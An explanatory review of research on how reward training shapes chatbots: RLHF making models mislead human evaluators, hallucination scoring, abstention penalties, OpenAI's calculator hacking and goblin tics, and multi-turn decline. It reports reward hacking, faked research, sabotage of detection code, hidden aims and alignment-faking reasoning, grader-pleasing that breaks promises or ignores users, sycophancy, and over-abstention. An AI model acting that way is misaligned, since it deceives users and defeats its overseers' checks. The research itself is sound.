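After the model's training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and neither knew whether the work came from the model before or after training.

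| | Reading, reward model made for the task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

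### The dispute over the result

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR, the conference that had published the paper. During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually had no way to find the correct answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

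They then repeated the reading task with the general reward model, a newer chatbot (Llama 3.1) and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they left out part of the story again but kept the newer chatbot, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to cut long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. However, their own evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was imitating.

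The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training misleads people by default, at least for the reading task. It does not show that people would have judged the corrected model's answers more accurately, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study. The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Neither side disputes that when the policy and the reward model both lacked access to the evidence, training produced better arguments for wrong answers, and that those arguments also persuaded people who had access to it.

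In a related experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants trained for customers' immediate satisfaction. The customer could see only prices, while the assistant had a table of product features. When the table had no entry for the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still largely tracked the facts but had become less likely to report them. The study is not a replication of Wen and colleagues' result, because the reward was a customer's satisfaction rather than a paid rater's verdict.

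### Why guessing pays

Even a judge with an answer key can encourage bluffing if it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, persist because of this kind of scoring. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

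Pretraining makes some of these errors likely, because many facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but not if guessing earns a higher score.

Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −λ. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of

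p − λ · (1 − p)

Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the expected score is simply p, so even a wild guess beats "I don't know". With a penalty, answering pays only when p · (1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
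| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the grader sets the penalty at t / (1 − t). (For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks still favour guessing. They would prefer the established benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. One model could then do well at every threshold by answering more cautiously when the penalty is higher.

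The argument describes the best strategy for taking a test, but a developer doesn't have to train on the same scores it advertises. The argument also depends on how well the model can tell what it knows. On a single training question, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so the reward doesn't favour either. Over many questions, the reward favours guessing, because guesses sometimes earn a point and abstentions never do.

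Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" is too coarse. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose receive the same penalty, and a biography with one false date counts as an error just like one that is false throughout. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on who uses the answer and for what.

### Training with a penalty for errors

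Several teams tried such rewards in 2026. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a positive reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it declined to answer 41% of the questions. It answered the remaining 48.7% correctly, which is about 83% of the questions it attempted. A smaller model given the same reward declined to answer any questions. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

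*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compares the formula with training results. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, began with 70.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering. At 1.25 times that penalty, it still answered 94% of problems, because within 40 steps training had raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to make answering the better choice. At four times that penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80%, and by step 80 it had stopped answering.

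A model that is right 80% of the time overall is probably right more than 90% of the time on the easier problems, and it could have earned reward by answering only those. Instead, it seems to have learned a single habit for all problems. Such a habit is hard to reverse because once every sampled reply is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and training stalls. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

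Other methods adjust the reward or the threshold. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search the web, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question. It is roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when that chance is below about half. The reward for abstaining shrinks if the model abstains too often. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty limits a model to one balance between answering and abstaining. Its method instead trains a model to follow a stated confidence target, and the paper reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

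These results support what Kalai and colleagues argue about rewards, because changing the score changed how often models guessed. They also show that a penalty can teach a model to decline questions without teaching it to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. A chatbot that declines 41% of medical questions may be safer, but many users would find it less useful.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

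A model can also earn reward for appearing to check its answers. OpenAI found a behaviour it calls calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model used its browser tool to do a sum, then behaved as though it had searched the web, so a user could think it had researched the answer. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this was the most frequent misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured across several GPT-5 models.

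OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, but its 2026 account does not identify the reward that encouraged it. The reward may have treated any browser use as a proxy for research. This would explain the pattern, because typing a sum into the browser would then earn as much credit as a real search, with less effort.

The behaviour is hard to spot from the reply alone. OpenAI's graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 answer the latest message in real conversations from before its release, and ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. But OpenAI ran the audit retrospectively, and one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence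 of what such an audit can find.

Calculator hacking continued in the next models, occurring in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not forecast this increase.

### Where checking helps

An obvious response is to reward only what a program can check, give models tools for looking things up, and use better graders for the rest. The evidence for this approach is strongest in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style problems. (In RLAIF, a model supplies the feedback.) In one set of runs, a weaker model judged the answers without an answer key, and in another, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

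| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker model as judge | 72.6% |
| The same judge, after reading a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic was the same model that solved the problems, and it earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Its objections closed about 45% of the gap to the answer key. They also kept accuracy near its peak, which may matter more when there is no answer key to show when to stop. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each one to 150 words.

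The difference between the reward on training problems and on new ones was larger with the answer key than with the model judge, so even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that what the model learns will carry over to new problems.

For programming, the benefit depends on how much the tests cover. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was an automatic check that ran only the two simplest tests. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. Most requests for code come without a full set of tests, so a chatbot's programs can pass the available checks and still be wrong.

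Search helps with factual questions. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. The grader was another model with web access, so it could miss errors that a search doesn't reveal. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

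Other results in the same document support that caution. OpenAI removed images from prompts and then asked about them. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model following the required format instead of admitting that it could not see an image. Over the same period, the share of real traffic in which OpenAI's monitors found any deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can deceive less overall and still bluff more in particular situations.

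Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on values. Of the three remedies, only better graders apply directly to these tasks, and in Scale AI's medical rubric experiment, a stronger grader made fewer mistakes but still did not account for faults its rubric left out. A critic might point out such faults, but Kenton and colleagues tested their critic only on mathematics, where they could check whether the judge had been persuaded of something false.

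## How rewarded behaviour spreads beyond where it was rewarded

Rewarding a behaviour on some prompts can make it more likely on others, because the same parameters produce every reply. If a developer rewards jokes only when a user asks for entertainment, the chatbot can also start joking more in its answers to tax questions. In the formula for the best policy, which treats each prompt separately, that reward would leave the tax answers unchanged.

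### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

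The rise with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which means that mentions per reply were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. Even so, a third of the mentions were in replies to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

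The instructions explain part of the concentration. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare, for each task, the replies written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the replies with either word higher.

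OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but it found that the two words also became more common without the instructions during training, by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if the share of replies containing the words rose from 2% to 6% with the instructions, it might rise from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. This pattern would arise if training had raised the words' log-probability by about the same amount with or without the instructions.

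OpenAI thinks further training then reinforced the habit. Developers reuse replies from reinforcement learning as examples for SFT, so a tic that one round of training rewards can appear in the examples for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

| What OpenAI measured | What it inferred | What remains open |
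|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets | The reward drove the increase | How large the advantage was, and what the same model would have done without it |
| Mentions rose in similar proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions | The habit transferred from Nerdy training | Whether some other change in training raised both |
| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature words | Reused replies reinforced the habit | How much of the later increase came from those examples |

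OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with Nerdy. The feedback loop could explain this increase, but the Nerdy reward may also have influenced GPT-5.5 directly, since the model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the two effects, such as training a model on the old examples without the reward.

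Transfer is still the most likely explanation, since the audit identified a specific reward that favoured the words and the timing fits. OpenAI has removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering matters because a habit can persist without a direct reward, as emojis did in Meta's character models. It was too late to retrain GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it as forbidding talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

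### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Harmful behaviour, such as cheating, can spread too. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass without running.

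The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every test of broader misbehaviour, although it had not been rewarded for any of that behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about appearing aligned while hiding other aims.

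Ordinary safety training on chat prompts fixed this only partly. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

The most surprising remedy was to add a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens that conduct. Cheating with permission has no such associations.

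Wang and colleagues propose instead that hacks spread because the model learns a general strategy of treating its evaluator as separate from the task and satisfying it by whatever means work. This explanation seems incomplete, because the inoculated model exploited its evaluator just as often but misbehaved far less elsewhere. The way the prompt framed the cheating must also have mattered.

The experiment shows what can happen in realistic training but doesn't measure how often it does, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating would work. Inoculation is also an incomplete remedy, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation. Preventing the cheating also worked in Anthropic's experiment, as did making the safety training more varied.

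Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including ones outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Transfer is therefore useful as well as risky, and developers rely on it when they hope that a model trained on a few thousand situations will behave well in millions of others.

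### Reward as a target or a shaping force

These cases do not settle what a model learns when a reward changes its behaviour. It may acquire habits that happened to earn reward, or it may learn to pursue reward itself or the approval of whatever grades it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that people too readily assume that systems trained by reinforcement learning seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, but the system doesn't have to want reward, or even represent it. Turner's example is a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish. It might learn a rule that contains no idea of reward and simply triggers a grabbing movement whenever its classifier detects rubbish near the middle of its view.

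The goblin mentions fit this explanation well. The Nerdy reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy instructions. A model that pursued reward and could detect when it applied would have gained nothing by mentioning goblins in other conversations, but a strengthened habit would carry over to them.

Goal misgeneralisation is related to Turner's idea and easily confused with it. Turner argues that reward need not become a model's goal, but this doesn't guarantee that the goal a model does acquire will be the intended one. The agent that kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone had both a shaped habit, in Turner's sense, and the wrong goal.

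The opposing view starts from the same mechanism. If training strengthens whatever leads to reward, it should also strengthen thinking about how to get reward, provided that such thinking works. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls any computation that influences what an AI does a cognitive pattern, and predicts that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training selects. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with, much as a conclusion in Bayesian reasoning depends on the prior as well as the evidence. The same two factors therefore determine whether rules like the robot's or explicit reasoning about reward gain more influence. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this vocabulary may suit alignment research better than the current one because it corresponds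 more closely to what training changes.

Pursuing reward is also only one of several motives that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take nearby motivations just as seriously. It uses "fitness-seeking" for the whole family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, cites as evidence that current models hard-code the answers to test cases, train on test data and play down problems in their work. Each of these could equally be a habit that training reinforced, so these examples can't settle whether models have such motives.

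The answer affects which fixes will work. More varied training fixed the shield-gathering agent, but it may not fix a model that pursues reward, because such a model works out what the grader rewards in each new situation and gets the highest score. Penalising its bad behaviour might only teach it that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. When there is no grader, or the grader is flawed, nothing keeps such a model behaving as its developer intended.

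### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to distinguish habit from the pursuit of reward. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a world where the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In one case, the models believed that their grader and their users wanted different ways of writing a loop.

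For each authority's preference they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described only what the authorities preferred, never how AI models responded, so that the model couldn't simply imitate an example. Then the researchers gave both copies the same tasks. If R is the share of solutions that show some feature f, the measure is

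gap = logit R( grader wants f, other wants the opposite ) − logit R( grader wants the opposite, other wants f )

where logit R is the logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In early trials, the documents described only one authority at a time, so the results didn't show which authority a model had been trained to please. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain list format, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and used that format. The method worked once the documents put two authorities in conflict. The researchers tested it on short Python tasks with three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it identified the right authority for each.

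They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
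|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed would earn reward. In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. When the grader rewarded honesty, the checkpoint kept its promise almost every time, even though the leadership wanted the job finished.

The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in more ordinary choices. The researchers tested three questions of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, checkpoints increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over those of other authorities. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, the model's tendency to favour one over the other changed comparatively little or not at all, so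 training had not just made the model more responsive to documents in general.

Learning to cheat strengthened the effect. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit its tests shifted by 86. This somewhat supports the idea that a model which learns to cheat becomes more sensitive to its grader in general, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic's inoculated model misbehaved so much less.

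Some checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader. When a user asked for an odd number but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, a late checkpoint deliberately ignored the user. The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity. Across their reward-seeking tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading transcripts would miss some of the behaviour. Anthropic has reported signs of the same behaviour in the training of a released model, Claude Fable 5. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

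The o3 results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which beliefs about reward play little part in what a trained model does, but they don't show that reward is the model's ultimate aim. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include any model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, even one that wants approval as a means to something else. They also treat it as a matter of degree that may vary by setting, so a model that attends closely to graders in programming tasks may not do so in casual chat. The checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the promise-breaking comparison covers only two of them.

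*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in OLMo 3, which was chosen because copies from before and after its training on verifiable rewards are public. This was one person's project during a course, with far fewer resources than the original study, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 result applies to reinforcement learning in general.

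### Which habits training favours

If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, researchers would like to predict which. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes its approach from population genetics. It concerns a common algorithm, GRPO, that writes several replies to each prompt and compares every reply's reward with the average of its group. Suppose a share p of the replies show some behaviour, such as a goblin metaphor or an apology. In each batch of training, the log-weight of that behaviour changes by

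κη · p · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe and Ā is the behaviour's average advantage, meaning how far its rewards lie above the group's average in standard deviations. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, then Ā = g · (1 − p), because advantages within a group average zero. The change is therefore κη · g · p · (1 − p).

The product p · (1 − p), which also appeared in the formula for sycophancy, is tiny when a behaviour is rare. With g held constant, a behaviour that starts in 1% of replies takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. Starting from 0.1% takes more than nine times as long as starting from 1%. The state of the model after SFT therefore matters a lot, but it isn't decisive. The developers of Beam found that many behaviours relevant to alignment were already present at that stage, but that reinforcement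 learning could change their frequency dramatically. Using both the starting frequency and the reward advantage improved their predictions. They also compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

That calculation covers one behaviour in one setting. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from before the December 2026 paper below, adds the spread between settings. In each training environment, the expected reward is

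q · s + (1 − q) · l

Here q is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is the reward it gets when it does, and l is the reward it gets from local skills, meaning habits that work in that environment. If s starts out higher than l, training favours reward-seeking. But if q is very small, the model practises local skills nearly all the time, so l may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking then loses its advantage.

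More environments can change the outcome. If local skills don't transfer between environments but reasoning about reward does, then each of N environments adds to the same general tendency, while each local skill still has to improve by itself. In a simplified version, with s fixed and q starting at a small value q₀, reward-seeking takes over roughly when

N · G > 1 / q₀

where G is the advantage s − l added up over the time that the local skills need to catch up. If G is 1, a tendency that starts in 1% of attempts needs about 100 environments, and one that starts in 0.1% needs about 1,000. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of trade-off, with a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes between the starting probability and the diversity needed.

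The model rests on strong assumptions, as its author acknowledges. It assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds and that reasoning about reward helps at first. One commenter objected that arithmetic also transfers widely, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If general skills like arithmetic improve quickly, they can close the gap just as local skills do, and more varied training need not favour reward-seeking.

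Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such arguments quantitative. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, gives researchers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model suggests this is because spreading the same amount of training over more environments leaves less practice for each local skill, while a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all of it.

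This prediction poses a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it helped in Anthropic's experiment. The two effects are compatible because variety removes habits that fail in some of the new environments but does not discourage a strategy that succeeds in all of them. The o3 and OLMo 3 results would fit the prediction if o3's training was more varied, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

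Rewarded behaviour may also spread to some situations but not others. *RL creates split personas* raises the possibility that a model behaves differently depending on whether it thinks a program or another model is grading the task. Anthropic's cheating model showed a similar split after safety training, behaving well in chat but badly in agentic work. If models do split their behaviour this way, developers can't assume that a reward will affect only the situations where it was applied, or that it will affect all situations. Its reach would depend on which situations the model treats as similar, and these may not be the ones its developers would group together.

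## Rewards for single replies, use in long conversations

Most published methods for training chatbots, like InstructGPT's, score a single reply to a fixed conversation. With a real user, the conversation continues. The reply becomes part of what the chatbot reads next, and it influences what the user writes. Single-reply training therefore doesn't account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. It also gives the chatbot little practice in conversations shaped by its own earlier replies.

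### A question that pays off later

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners but doesn't mention that the family is vegetarian. The chatbot can write a plan immediately or first ask what the family eats. A grader who sees only the first reply gives the plan 0.8 and the question 0.5.

The immediate plan suits the family 40% of the time, and the conversation ends with a result worth 1.0. Otherwise the user objects, the chatbot patches the plan, and the result is worth 0.6. The average is 0.4 · 1.0 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.76. If the chatbot asks first, the plan is worth 0.95, minus 0.05 for the user's trouble in answering, which leaves 0.90.

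| First reply | Score of that reply | Value of the finished conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A plan at once | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| A question | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the starting model asks the question 20% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 asks it about 1% of the time under the single-reply score and about 50% of the time under the value of the finished conversation. Adding up the scores of both replies still favors answering without asking. If the second reply earns 0.8 either way, answering without asking totals 1.6, compared with 1.3 for asking first.

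A bonus for asking questions would be the wrong fix, because the chatbot should ask only when it can't guess well what would suit the family. If an immediate plan suits the family with probability p, it is worth 0.6 + 0.4p on average, which is more than the 0.90 for asking first when p is above 75%.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) gives an example of this from programming. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary chat model immediately wrote one that also put the text into lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The user corrected it, but the final program was still wrong. A model trained to consider later turns asked about the user's set-up first, and its program passed every test. A judge scoring helpfulness preferred the first model's immediate program to the question, while a reward that included the next two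 or three turns strongly favoured the question.

### What models lose over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse chatbots perform when a request is spread over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and cut each into pieces. One arithmetic problem, about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, became five short messages, the last of which mentioned that some of the snowballs melt. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen chatbots attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

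All 15 models did worse, by an average of 39% across tasks. To check that splitting the instructions hadn't lost information, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single list, and performance stayed at 95% of the original level. The scores for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
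| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the details, guess the missing ones, and then keep relying on those guesses. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies contained more assumptions.

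A single-reply score would teach a model to answer early, as with the dinner plan. But Laban and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment can't show that the reward caused the habit. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misread what users want and have not lost any ability. A training result from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) supports the point about ability. In *Found in Conversation*, they had small open models learn from their own answers to the complete request, which brought the models' multi-turn performance to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

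Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found drops of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither set of results includes GPT-6 models.

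The same study tested whether a chatbot's earlier replies cause these failures. The researchers replaced every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. On tasks with a right answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations and caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail, a net gain of 108 in 1,924. Removing the replies helped most when the model was writing commands for other software, and it hurt in programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But in a check on 40 selected conversations with one model, removing the replies helped much more than just running the last turn again. The earlier replies clearly cause some of the failures, but removing all of them is too crude a remedy.

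### Drift over days and weeks

A long history can also make a chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from them.

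| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. The length of the history may matter too, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the student. The profile result fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that even a one-paragraph profile makes models agree more. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) warns that commercial-style memory systems, which carry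 notes from one chat to the next, may also increase sycophancy.

Safety behaviour can also weaken in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that went against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not say why. One possibility is that the safety training consisted mostly of short conversations.

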